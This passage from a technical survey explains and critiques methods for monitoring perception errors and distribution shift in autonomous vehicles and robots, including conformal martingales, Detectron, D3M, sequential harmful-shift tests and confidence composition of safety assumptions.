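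In the August 2025 preprint, the theorem's formula refers to trajectories of the old system, but the proof in the appendix uses trajectories of the new one. Only the proof's version supports the intended conclusion, so anyone quoting the theorem should check which system the conference version uses. The formula also presents the outer probability as one over possible validation datasets, but a posterior probability is a degree of belief given one dataset, and it depends on the prior.

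The score can drop even when the car has become safer. If the network became more accurate, the rate for the smallest errors could rise above its old upper limit. The score would then drop to zero, because it depends only on whether rates have left their ranges, regardless of direction.

The size of the cells affects both results. Peper and colleagues tried four widths on the goal-reaching agent, all with $\alpha = 0.05$:

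| Cell width | Lower bound on success | Validity score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 0.067 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 0.695 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 | 0.406 |

Smaller cells give a stronger bound because they leave less doubt about where the agent is, but each cell gets fewer data points. Some of these figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. For the same width of 0.5 and the same $\alpha$, the paper elsewhere lists bounds from ten starting positions, and the highest is 0.843. The bound also depends heavily on where the grid falls, since changing the width by 0.05 moves it from 0.067 to 0.695.

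The method needs many estimates paired with true states, about 100,000 for the original Mountain Car model and additional pairs for every new environment. It counts these estimates as independent, but successive camera frames often share the same fog or glare. Twenty-eight frames from one foggy minute may provide little more evidence than a single frame, and the posterior would then be too narrow.

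*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) applies a similar model to a more realistic task, automatic braking in a driving simulator with the object detector YOLO11. It proves that its IMDP is conservative with a probability the user chooses.

### Updating a verification model during operation

A machine can also update the rates while it operates and recompute the guarantee. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, do this for events such as failed attempts at a task. If experts expect a rate $\lambda_0$ and trust it as much as $t_0$ minutes of observation, then after $n$ events in $t$ minutes the expected rate is

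$$\lambda = \frac{t_0\lambda_0 + n}{t_0 + t}$$

Because experts disagree, the method accepts a range for each prior value. Suppose they expect 0.1 to 0.2 failures a minute and give that estimate a weight of 10 to 20 minutes. If four failures then occur in 10 minutes, the expected rate lies between (20 × 0.1 + 4)/30 = 0.2 and (10 × 0.2 + 4)/20 = 0.3 failures a minute. This range reflects only the disagreement about the prior. If the experts agreed, the range would shrink to a single number however few data there were, so it cannot replace a confidence interval.

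Catastrophic failures need a different calculation because the robot will usually have seen none. Zhao and colleagues require only rough prior statements about the failure rate, such as an 88% probability that it is below a certain value. They then compute the lowest and highest expected rates that any prior consistent with those statements could give after $t$ minutes without a failure.

The demonstration used a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects and cleans six mooring chains at a wind farm. Before each cleaning attempt, the vehicle updates its rates and has a model checker test its possible plans. A plan must keep the probability of catastrophic damage at or below 5% and use no more than the remaining energy. At the third chain, all eight plans initially met these requirements. Seven still met them after one failed attempt, and five after two. The vehicle chose one of the five and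 succeeded on the third attempt.

The model checker took nearly all the computing time, which is feasible here because the model is small. Peper and colleagues' Mountain Car model has about 23,000 transitions and took 300 seconds to build on a laptop, so a car couldn't rebuild it at every step.

A posterior based on many observations can also be slow to change. After 1,000 estimates in clear weather, ten more in fog barely alter the rates. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) uses a learning rate to reduce the weight of old observations in a Dirichlet posterior. For example, if every update multiplied the old counts by 0.9 before adding the new one, the total weight could never exceed about 10 observations. The rates would respond quickly to fog, but the posterior would stay wide. With eleven bins and ranges as narrow as those above, the validity score would be low even in clear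 weather.

Counting becomes impractical when the quantities are continuous. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) instead keeps a probability for each of several learned models and multiplies it by the probability that model assigned to the latest transition. This ranks the models but can't show that all of them are wrong. If two equally probable models assigned probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 to an observed transition, the first would end up with a probability of 91%.

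### Testing the ranges without estimating every rate

A monitor can also test the old ranges directly. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) treats this as betting against the model. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by a payoff after each observation. The payoffs must average at most 1 under every set of rates the model allows. If the model is right, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however long the run.

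In their example, the model says a move to the right succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, but wind has raised the true probability to 0.95. A bet multiplies the wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. The bet is allowed because its average payoff under the model is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, which is below 1. In the wind, the wealth grows by about 4.6% per move to the right on average, so it takes roughly 67 such moves to reach 20, the alarm level for $\alpha = 0.05$.

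Kurečka and colleagues point out that monitors which estimate each transition separately need many visits to the same states. Counting errors in 1,008 separate cells has the same drawback. The monitor they propose combines evidence from transitions with similar features, such as nearby positions. In tests covering 925 cases in 23 environments, it detected mismatches faster than earlier monitors, and good features greatly reduced the number of mismatches it missed.

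### What could replace the true state

Zhao and colleagues assume that the robot can observe its true state. That is reasonable for a cleaning attempt, which visibly succeeds or fails. But a machine can't directly observe a perception error, because it has access only to the estimated state and not the true one.

The theory behind the betting monitor also covers models that predict observations instead of true states. A car could therefore test whether its sequence of position estimates is plausible under the model. This test needs no labels, but like a test of trace consistency, it can miss a steady bias.

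Another option is to compute a belief, which is a probability for each possible true state given the estimates and actions so far. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) does this with ranges for the error rates, which gives a set of beliefs instead of one. Suppose a car is equally likely to be in cell A or cell B, and the network outputs "A" with a probability of 70–90% when the car is in A and 10–30% when it is in B. If the network outputs "A", the probability that the car is in A is between 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3) = 0.70 and 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90.

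Scarbro and Mangal use these beliefs in a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions. If the shield requires a probability of at least 0.8, it blocks an action that is safe only in A, because the lowest belief in A is 0.70. With rates from the middle of the ranges, the belief would have been 0.80 and the shield would have allowed the action. In four case studies, the version with a proof was practical only for smaller models. A faster version based on sampling handled larger models, but without the same guarantee.

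Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two kinds of shift. A new controller changes how often the machine visits each state but not the error rates within each state, and their method is robust to that. Fog changes the error rates, and the guarantee holds only while the true rates stay in the learned ranges. The beliefs are therefore a poor replacement for true states when checking whether those rates still hold. A monitor could add 0.7 of a count to cell A and 0.3 to cell B, but it would have calculated those shares from the error rates it was checking.

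A second sensor avoids that circularity if its errors are independent of the camera's. Its errors must also be small compared with the bin width. If bins are 0.1 wide, a reference that is off by 0.1 puts errors in the wrong bin. Lidar could supply reference positions on a clear day, but fog can scatter laser light as well as block the camera's view. If both sensors were wrong by the same amount, the monitor would record small errors and could give a high validity score.

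## Turning a stream of scores into an alarm

A monitor that scores every frame from a camera running at 30 frames a second will raise 18 false alarms a minute if 1% of familiar frames cross its threshold. To reduce that to one an hour by moving the threshold alone, an engineer would have to set it so that only one familiar frame in 108,000 crosses it. Finding that threshold takes many hours of recorded driving, and a monitor that uses it could miss many real failures. Most monitors therefore combine the scores of several frames before they raise an alarm.

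### Windows and cumulative sums

The simplest way to combine scores is to count how many cross a threshold. For example, a monitor could raise an alarm only when at least 5 of the last 10 frames cross the 1% threshold. If frames were independent, this would happen by chance in about one window in 40 million, or less than once in 300 hours of driving. The drawback is a delay of at least five frames, or a sixth of a second.

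But successive frames often share the same glare or fog, so the real false-alarm rate will be far higher than this calculation suggests.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, has no fixed window. It adds up the amounts by which the scores $x_t$ exceed an allowance $\delta$, and it never falls below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \delta)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. With $\delta = 6$ and $\tau = 156$, scores of 4 keep the sum at zero. Scores of 14 add 8 per frame and raise an alarm after 20 frames, and scores of 36 raise one after 6. CUSUM can therefore detect a small, lasting increase that no single frame would reveal. Doubling $\tau$ would make false alarms rarer but would lengthen the two delays to 40 and 11 frames.

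### Conformal p-values and betting

Neither method says what false-alarm rate a given threshold will produce. Conformal p-values help by replacing each raw score with its rank among scores from familiar data. The engineer sets aside $n$ familiar images for calibration and gives each a nonconformity score $\alpha_i$, which can be any number meant to be higher for stranger inputs. A new image with score $\alpha$ gets the p-value

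$$p = \frac{\#\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha\}}{n}$$

If 20 of 2,000 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 0.01. When the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, apart from rounding. A poor nonconformity score makes shifts harder to detect, but it doesn't produce extra false alarms.

A test martingale accumulates evidence from a sequence of p-values. Like the betting monitor of Kurečka and colleagues, it starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by a payoff after each observation. The power martingale uses the payoff $\epsilon p^{\epsilon - 1}$, with $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, this is $0.5/\sqrt{p}$. A p-value of 0.01 then multiplies the wealth by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise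 the wealth from 1 to 125.

The bet is fair, because the average payoff over uniform p-values is

$$\int_0^1 \epsilon p^{\epsilon-1}\,dp = 1$$

Ville's inequality uses this fairness to limit false alarms over a whole run. Imagine that the monitor stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches $C$, or after $N$ frames if it never does. Choosing when to stop can't make a fair game profitable, so the average wealth at the end is still 1. In the runs that reached $C$, the final wealth is at least $C$, and in the others it is at least 0. Therefore

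$$1 \ge C \cdot P(\text{wealth reaches } C), \qquad P(\text{wealth reaches } C) \le \frac{1}{C}$$

This holds for every $N$, so with $C = 100$ the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, whereas the 1% threshold on single frames gave 18 false alarms a minute.

The guarantee makes the monitor slower to raise an alarm after a long quiet period. On familiar data, the wealth at $\epsilon = 0.5$ typically shrinks by about 18% per frame, so after 100 ordinary frames it is around four billionths. Reaching 100 then takes 15 p-values of 0.01 instead of 3.

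An engineer can avoid this by resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which makes the test a form of CUSUM. Resetting gives up the bound on the whole run and guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least $C$ frames. For $C = 100$, that is 3.3 seconds. A guarantee of one hour requires $C = 108{,}000$, which the wealth reaches after eight p-values of 0.01.

An image stranger than every calibration image gets a p-value of 0 and an infinite payoff. Adding 1 to both the count and $n$ prevents this.

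### Why video frames break the guarantee

The bound assumes that each new p-value is uniform whatever the earlier p-values were. Exchangeable data, whose order carries no information, meet this condition if the monitor adds each new image to the calibration set and breaks ties at random. Successive video frames are not exchangeable, because a truck that fills the view in one frame will still be there in the next.

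In the extreme case, a scene lasts one second and all 30 of its frames have the same p-value. Any value below 0.18 would take the wealth from 1 to more than 100, so about 18% of ordinary scenes would set off an alarm that was supposed to go off in at most 1% of runs.

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, try to get around this by drawing several samples from each frame. They use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model that turns an image into a probability distribution over short codes and can rebuild an image from any code. For each frame, they draw ten codes, rebuild ten images and measure how far each is from the original. This gives ten p-values and one martingale value. They average the martingale over all values of $\epsilon$, so they don't have to choose one, and pass its logarithm to a CUSUM.

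They argue that the rebuilt images are exchangeable and that the p-values are therefore independent and uniform. The images are exchangeable with one another, but they all come from the same frame, so if the VAE rebuilds that frame badly, all ten p-values will be small. In one of their ordinary episodes, the VAE rebuilt a speed-limit sign badly, and the evidence rose until the car passed the sign. Sampling gives a steadier score for each frame, but Ville's bound still doesn't apply.

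Their other detector is much faster. It uses a network trained by deep support vector data description (SVDD) to map familiar images close to a central point, and an image's distance from that point is its nonconformity score. Each frame gives only one p-value, and the martingale covers a sliding window of recent frames. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that these p-values may not be independent, and that without the window the martingale would keep growing even on familiar video.

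Both detectors were tested on emergency braking in the driving simulator CARLA. The perception network had been trained on light rain, and in 92 of 200 episodes the rain grew heavier than anything in training. The rain changed the images but not the tyres' grip. The simulator produced 20 frames a second.

| Detector | Threshold $\tau$ | False alarms | Missed shifts | Average delay in frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
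| VAE, 5 samples | 42 | 2 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 17.9 |
| VAE, 5 samples | 49 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 19.8 |
| VAE, 10 samples | 156 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 18.7 |
| SVDD, 20-frame window | 16 | 1 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 12.0 |
| SVDD, 20-frame window | 17 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 13.3 |

In the settings without false alarms, the delay was 0.7 to 1 second. A car travelling at the starting speeds of 90 to 100 km/h covers roughly 17 to 28 metres in that time.

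The false-alarm counts offer limited reassurance because they may cover very little driving. If the 7-second episode that Cai and Koutsoukos describe is typical, the 108 ordinary episodes total less than 13 minutes, and a monitor that averages ten false alarms an hour could easily produce none in that time. They also chose the thresholds by searching for an average delay under 25 frames, and they don't mention using separate episodes for that search.

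The VAE took 37 milliseconds per frame with 10 samples. With 20 samples it took 75 milliseconds, which is longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames. SVDD took about 2 milliseconds per frame.

### Recency prediction

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) deals with correlation by using only one image from each episode, such as one trip along a runway. The method pairs each new image with a held-back old one, shuffles the two, and has a small neural network predict which is newer.

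If nothing has changed, the guess is right with a probability of exactly one half, however good the network is. Both orders of the two images are then equally likely, and the network gives the same answer either way, so it is right in one case and wrong in the other. After $n$ guesses, of which $S_n$ were right, the wealth is

$$M_n = \frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^n}$$

A right guess multiplies the wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, which average to 1. If the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 100, Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm to 1% (the paper cites a closely related result by Doob). After each guess, the new image joins the training data and the network trains a little more, so it can learn to recognize a change it has never seen.

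With these payoffs, the method also needs at least 13 episodes to raise an alarm, even if every guess is right. The wealth tends to grow only if the network guesses right more than 62% of the time, so a change that the network can barely detect may never raise an alarm.

Luo and colleagues tested recency prediction on an aircraft taxiing in a flight simulator. The old images came from mornings and afternoons, and the new ones from an evening that gradually grew dark. Recency prediction raised an alarm in all 100 trials, after an average of 14.5 episodes. A conformal martingale that used distances between images took 161 episodes on average and missed the shift in 34 trials. The same martingale with features from a trained network took 37 episodes on average and missed the shift in one trial. In 300 trials without a shift, recency prediction raised two false alarms (0.67%), within the 1% limit.

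In a hardware test, a floating robot had to approach a docking target, and the experimenters added a white strip to the target after each episode. The alarm came at episode 21, and the robot first failed at episode 30. Neither conformal martingale raised an alarm before the failure.

The method suits slow changes across many episodes, such as a camera lens getting dirty. It can't help a single car that drives into fog, although Luo and colleagues point out that a large fleet could supply enough episodes at once. It also responds to any change the network can detect, whether or not the change causes errors. Cai and Koutsoukos ran into the same problem when they painted misleading lines on a simulated road. Their detectors raised an alarm in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69.

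### Detectron: training classifiers to disagree

Some tests try to detect only harmful shifts. Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) introduce in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, takes a deployed classifier and a batch of new, unlabelled inputs. It trains further classifiers to answer correctly on the old training data while contradicting the deployed classifier on the new batch. This is hard if the old data determine the answers for the new inputs, so if a further classifier succeeds, the deployed classifier's answers on the new batch are open to doubt.

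In a batch of $m$ inputs, each disagreement with the deployed classifier has a weight of $1/(m+1)$, so disagreeing on the whole batch counts for less than classifying one more training example correctly. There are at most five new classifiers, and each concentrates on the inputs where all the earlier ones agreed with the deployed classifier. The test statistic is the share of the batch on which at least one new classifier disagrees with the deployed one.

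Ginsberg and colleagues run the same procedure 100 times on batches of familiar data and raise an alarm if the new batch produces more disagreement than 95% of those. On 100 photographs, ten training steps were enough to separate familiar from unfamiliar data almost perfectly, but after very long training the classifiers disagreed on almost everything, familiar or not.

A variant of Detectron compares the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions instead of counting disagreements. It usually detected more shifts.

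### D3M: sampling disagreement instead of training it

Detectron needs the training data and several rounds of training whenever a new batch arrives. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, replace that training with samples from a Bayesian last layer. Their method, D3M, has three stages:

1. **Train.** The network learns to output a Gaussian distribution over the logits for each input. Its prediction $\bar y_i$ for input $i$ is the class with the highest softmax probability, averaged over that distribution.
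2. **Calibrate.** The method picks $m$ familiar inputs at random from held-out data. For each one, it draws 5,000 sets of logits $z_i^{(k)}$, divides them by a temperature $T$, applies the softmax, and draws a label $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ at random from the resulting probabilities. It records the largest disagreement with the deployed model over the 5,000 draws, and repeats the whole procedure 1,000 times.
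3. **Deploy.** It computes the same maximum for a batch of $m$ new inputs and raises an alarm if the result reaches the top 10% of the 1,000 recorded values.

In symbols, the maximum disagreement is

$$\phi = \max_{k}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i^{(k)} \ne \bar y_i\}, \qquad \hat y_i^{(k)} \sim \text{softmax}\!\left(z_i^{(k)}/T\right)$$

Nguyen and colleagues draw labels at random because samples of the last layer alone mostly agree with the average prediction. With random labels, low confidence raises the disagreement even when all the sampled logits are the same. For example, if every draw gives the predicted class a probability of 0.9 on a batch of ten inputs, each random label differs from the prediction 10% of the time. The largest disagreement over 5,000 draws is then almost always 5 or 6 out of 10. If the probability falls to 0.6, the largest disagreement is 9 or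 10.

The temperature strengthens this effect. It was 1 in most of the experiments but 2 for images of tissue, where it softened the probabilities further. Dusk could therefore set off an alarm by making a network less certain, even if all its answers stayed correct. A confidently wrong answer would add almost nothing to the disagreement.

Three of the datasets contain shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart disease records from other hospitals, tissue images from another hospital (Camelyon17), and newly collected photographs in the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The table gives the share of shifted batches that raised an alarm.

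| Data | Inputs per batch | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 24% | 45% | 38% |
| Heart disease | 20 | 57% | 88% | 25% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 82% | 100% | 69% |
| Photographs | 10 | 37% | 35% | 40% |
| Photographs | 20 | 54% | 56% | 45% |
| Photographs | 50 | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| Tissue images | 10 | 97% | 97% | 89% |
| Tissue images | 20 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
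| Tissue images | 50 | 96% | 100% | 99% |

D3M detected at least 99% of the shifts in all three datasets when each batch had 200 inputs. With 50 inputs per batch, its detection rate on heart disease had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between training runs.

The design of the comparison favours D3M. Its alarm threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of familiar batches, while the Detectron figures match those Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also left out Detectron's stronger entropy variant and counted only the D3M training runs that kept false alarms on familiar data below 10%. They chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the shifts being tested, which an engineer preparing for unknown conditions can't do. At the 5% level, an ordinary deep ensemble had already detected 74% of the batches of 50 photographs.

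D3M's main advantage is that it needs no training data and no further training after deployment. On video, though, false alarms would again be frequent, because at 30 frames a second a batch of 50 fills every 1.7 seconds, and a 10% false-alarm rate per batch means 3.6 false alarms a minute. The frames in such a batch also show nearly the same scene, while the calibration batches are random selections of inputs. Both methods are for classifiers, so using them with the Mountain Car estimator would first require a rule for how far apart two positions must be to count as a disagreement.

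### The claim to ignore harmless shifts

Nguyen and colleagues claim that D3M provably resists raising alarms on harmless shifts. The proof covers an idealized version for two classes. That version searches through every classifier that does well on the old data for the one that disagrees most with the deployed model, instead of sampling.

The proof also defines harm by disagreement between classifiers, not by a drop in the deployed model's accuracy. A shift counts as deteriorating if some other classifier that does well on the old data disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new data than on the old. The deployed model might be right whenever the two disagree.

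To connect the two definitions, Nguyen and colleagues assume that the correct answer for a given input stays the same, which rules out concept shift. They also require the disagreement to rise by at least $2(\kappa + \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the classifiers' error on the old data and $\kappa$ limits how much the probability of any set of inputs can change between the old data and the new. The inputs on which two classifiers disagree form such a set, so the disagreement can rise by at most $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the required rise is 0.24, but the largest possible rise is 0.10. No shift can meet the condition, so the proof doesn't show that a deteriorating shift, as they define it, is harmful.

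The reverse does hold if the correct labelling rule is among the classifiers considered, because that rule disagrees with the deployed model more often when the model becomes less accurate.

The distinction matters most for large networks. Nguyen and colleagues note that when models are very flexible, their definition counts most shifts as deteriorating, which leaves few harmless shifts for the guarantee to cover. Their bound on false alarms also contains a term of order $\exp(-n\varepsilon_0^2 + d)$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\varepsilon_0$ is a margin of error and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of the model's flexibility. If $d$ is a million, which is modest for an image network, and $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.05, the term becomes small only with more than 400 million training examples.

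D3M can also fail to detect a real shift if the deployed model is poorly trained. In that case, other acceptable classifiers already disagree with it often on familiar data, so the new data may not raise the maximum disagreement.

The experimental evidence on harmless shifts comes from a network that predicted death within 14 days from the hospital records of more than 200,000 patients. The network's performance hardly changed over several years, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the methods it was compared with. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the network on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85, performance dropped, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change. These results are encouraging, but they come from one dataset with one harmless shift and no images.

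### Sequential tests for harmful shift

Repeating a batch test raises the chance of a false alarm, just as repeating a threshold test does. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) instead limits that chance over the whole run. It extends a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks a model's average error but needs the correct answer for every new input.

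One method replaces correct answers with a second model, trained to estimate the first model's error on each input. The estimates can be poor as long as they tend to be higher where the true errors are higher. The method uses labelled old data to choose a cut-off above which an estimate counts as a probable large error, then monitors the share of new inputs whose estimates exceed it. It bounds that share with a confidence sequence, a confidence interval that stays valid however often it is checked.

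For example, suppose the second model flags 10% of old inputs, 8% correctly and 2% wrongly. Later it has flagged 20% of new inputs. With a margin of 3 percentage points for the new data and 1 for the old, the lower limit on correctly flagged errors in the new data is 20 − 2 − 3 − 1 = 14%. This exceeds the upper limit for the old data, 8 + 1 = 9%, so the monitor raises an alarm.

Subtracting 2% relies on the assumption that the share of wrongly flagged inputs doesn't rise. If fog made the second model flag many images that the first still got right, the alarm would be false. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that the assumption always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in their experiments.

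Across thousands of artificial shifts in tables of data, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simple average of the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data from other states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts with 2% of its alarms false, while the simple average detected 1%. Most of the evidence comes from tables, although the method also worked on photographs of faces.

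Because the test uses the average since the start of the run, it can take a long time to detect a late failure. Suppose the flagged share has been 10% for 100,000 frames, a little under an hour, and then doubles. After another minute, the average has risen only to 10.2%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also bases its test on the average loss since the start, so it can have the same delay. Restarting the average at intervals would shorten the delay, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

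*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes weighted conformal test martingales, which Prinster and colleagues proposed in 2025. These adapt to mild covariate shifts, raise an alarm on harmful shifts, and indicate whether the cause is a concept shift or an extreme covariate shift. Identifying a concept shift still requires some labels.

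## Combining monitors into confidence in a safety guarantee

An alarm about unfamiliar images leaves open whether the machine's safety guarantee still holds. A guarantee is a result about a model, and it carries over to a real machine only under certain assumptions. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the link as

$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \wedge (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G)$$

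If the model $m$, built with data $x$, satisfies the guarantee $\hat{G}$, and the assumption $A$ holds for the whole situation $u$, then the real machine $w$ in surroundings $e$ satisfies the corresponding guarantee $G$.

An unfamiliar image affects the guarantee only if one of the guarantee's assumptions is also violated. Some guarantees, including those based on conformal prediction, assume that no distribution shift has occurred. Others assume only that the network's error stays below a limit, so they still hold if the network's output for an unfamiliar image is accurate.

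Ruchkin and colleagues propose CoCo (confidence composition), a framework for estimating the probability that a safety guarantee still applies. Engineers prove safety under explicit assumptions, build a calibrated monitor for each assumption, and combine the monitors' outputs into a single estimate.

### Finding the assumptions and their formula

Ruchkin and colleagues find assumptions under which the proof succeeds by dividing the possible starting states and model parameters into small boxes and running a verification program on each. The proof holds anywhere in the region formed by the boxes that pass. A single monitor for the whole region would be hard to build, so engineers split the assumption into parts and write a logical formula that connects them. The formula must imply the original assumption, so splitting can make the result more cautious but never less.

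An earlier position paper shows why the formula matters. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, consider an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles, using neural networks to read its sonar. The proof rests on six assumptions, but not all of them matter at every moment:

| Assumption | No obstacle detected | Obstacle detected |
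|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is in a state that the proof covers | Needed | Needed |
| It responds to commands as the model predicts | Needed | Needed |
| Errors in the distance and heading to the pipeline stay within a bound | Needed | Needed |
| The detector has not missed an obstacle | Needed | Not needed |
| The detected obstacle is real | Not needed | Needed |
| The error in the obstacle's distance stays within a bound | Not needed | Needed |

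The table follows the paper's explanation. Its printed formula swaps the assumptions about missed and false obstacles, apparently by mistake.

Requiring all six assumptions to hold at all times would be safe but needlessly cautious. If each had a confidence of 0.95 and they were independent, the confidence that all six hold would be 0.74. Only four of them matter when the detector reports no obstacle, and the confidence that those four hold would be 0.81.

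Each of the two CoCo case studies uses only two assumptions. In Mountain Car, one assumption is that the starting position and two sensor-noise parameters lie in the verified region. The monitor for this assumption computes its confidence by parameter sampling. It draws many combinations of the three values, weights each by how well it fits the observations, and outputs the share of the weight inside the region. For the underwater vehicle, a particle filter does much the same with the vehicle's present distance from the pipeline and its heading relative to it.

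In both studies, ModelGuard monitors the other assumption, that the machine moves as the model predicts. As printed, its output is 1 if it finds parameters that fit the trace, and otherwise the share of the parameter space it has ruled out. A trace for which it ruled out the whole space would then also score 1, so the intended value is presumably one minus that share.

### Calibrating each monitor

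Ruchkin and colleagues calibrate each monitor separately with Platt scaling, which adjusts the log-odds of its output $m$:

$$m' = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(c\,\text{LO}(m) + d\bigr)}, \qquad \text{LO}(m) = \log\frac{m}{1-m}$$

They fit $c$ and $d$ on runs where they know whether the assumption held. With $c = -0.5$ and $d = 0$, an output of 0.9 becomes 0.75. An output of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so this correction can't lower it unless the software first moves it slightly below 1. ModelGuard outputs 1 whenever it finds a fit, which may be one reason it was hard to calibrate.

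Unlike the expected calibration error (ECE), the conservative calibration error (CCE) counts only overconfidence:

$$\text{CCE}(M, A) = \max_{p}\,\bigl[\,p - P(A \mid M = p)\,\bigr]$$

The measure is negative if the monitor is underconfident at every level. Underconfidence may make the machine stop unnecessarily, while overconfidence can keep it moving when its safety guarantee no longer holds. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore count false alarms as safe and missed alarms as unsafe. This is a simplification, because a car that stops unnecessarily on a motorway is also in danger.

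A monitor can also get a low CCE simply by always outputting 0, which is never overconfident but is useless. Because the CCE is a maximum, a few unlucky cases at one confidence level can determine it.

To make a monitor more cautious, Ruchkin and colleagues change the loss they minimize when fitting $c$ and $d$:

$$-\sum_j \bigl[(1-\lambda)\,a_j \log m'_j + \lambda\,(1-a_j)\log(1-m'_j)\bigr]$$

Here $a_j$ is 1 if the assumption held in case $j$ and 0 if it failed. All cases count equally at $\lambda = 0.5$, but failures count four times as much at $\lambda = 0.8$. If the assumption holds in 80% of a group of similar cases, raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the best output for that group from 0.8 to 0.5.

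### Five ways to combine two confidences

The probability of an "or" in the formula can be rewritten in terms of an "and", since $P(A_1 \vee A_2) = P(A_1) + P(A_2) - P(A_1 \wedge A_2)$. The difficult part is estimating $P(A_1 \wedge A_2)$, the probability that both assumptions hold.

Suppose two perfectly calibrated monitors, each checking a different assumption, report confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. In 100 such cases, the first assumption fails in 10 and the second in 20, on average. If the failures never coincide, both assumptions hold in 70 cases. If the 10 failures all fall among the 20, both hold in 80. Independent failures would coincide in 2 cases, which leaves 72. The two confidences alone therefore show only that the probability of both assumptions holding is between 0.7 and 0.8.

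| Function | Calculation | Result for 0.9 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | $M_1 M_2$ | 0.72 |
| Weighted average | $w_1 M_1 + w_2 M_2$, with more weight on the monitor that varies less | 0.85 with equal weights |
| Power product | $(M_1 M_2)^2$ for two monitors | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression | $1/(1 + e^{-w_0 - w_1 M_1 - w_2 M_2})$ | 0.69 if the fitted weights are −6, 4 and 4 |
| Sequential Bayes | Updates a running confidence with each pair of outputs | Depends on earlier outputs |

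The weighted average of 0.85 is too high to be the probability that both assumptions hold. That probability can't exceed the smaller of the two confidences, and an average is never below the smaller one. The power product is too low here, because the probability would be higher however the two assumptions were related.

The product, power product and weighted average don't require the monitors to run together before deployment. Logistic regression and sequential Bayes do, because engineers fit them to joint records of both monitors' outputs and whether the assumptions held. The Bayesian update is

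$$C_{t+1} = C_t \cdot \frac{P(M_1, M_2 \mid A_1 \wedge A_2)}{P(M_1, M_2)}$$

Suppose the current outputs are 1.5 times as common when both assumptions hold as they are overall. Two updates then raise a confidence of 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 1.125. A probability can't exceed 1, so an implementation needs to rescale the result. The rule also treats each pair of outputs as new evidence. In Mountain Car, ModelGuard uses the last six observations, so successive outputs share five of them, and counting the shared observations repeatedly pushes the confidence toward an extreme.

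Ruchkin and colleagues say that treating the assumptions as independent is conservative unless they share a cause of failure. But when two assumptions must both hold, a shared cause makes the independence estimate too low. If the assumptions hold with probabilities 0.90 and 0.80, independence gives 0.72, but if murky water breaks both at once, the true probability moves toward 0.80. A shared cause is dangerous when the machine needs only one of two things to work, such as a pair of redundant sensors, because the independence estimate is then too high. With the same probabilities, independence gives a 0.98 chance that at least one sensor works, but if the more reliable sensor fails only when the other does, the true figure is 0.90. Shared causes of failure are common within one component. According to the position paper, a blurry sonar image can cause missed obstacles, false obstacles and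 wrong distances.

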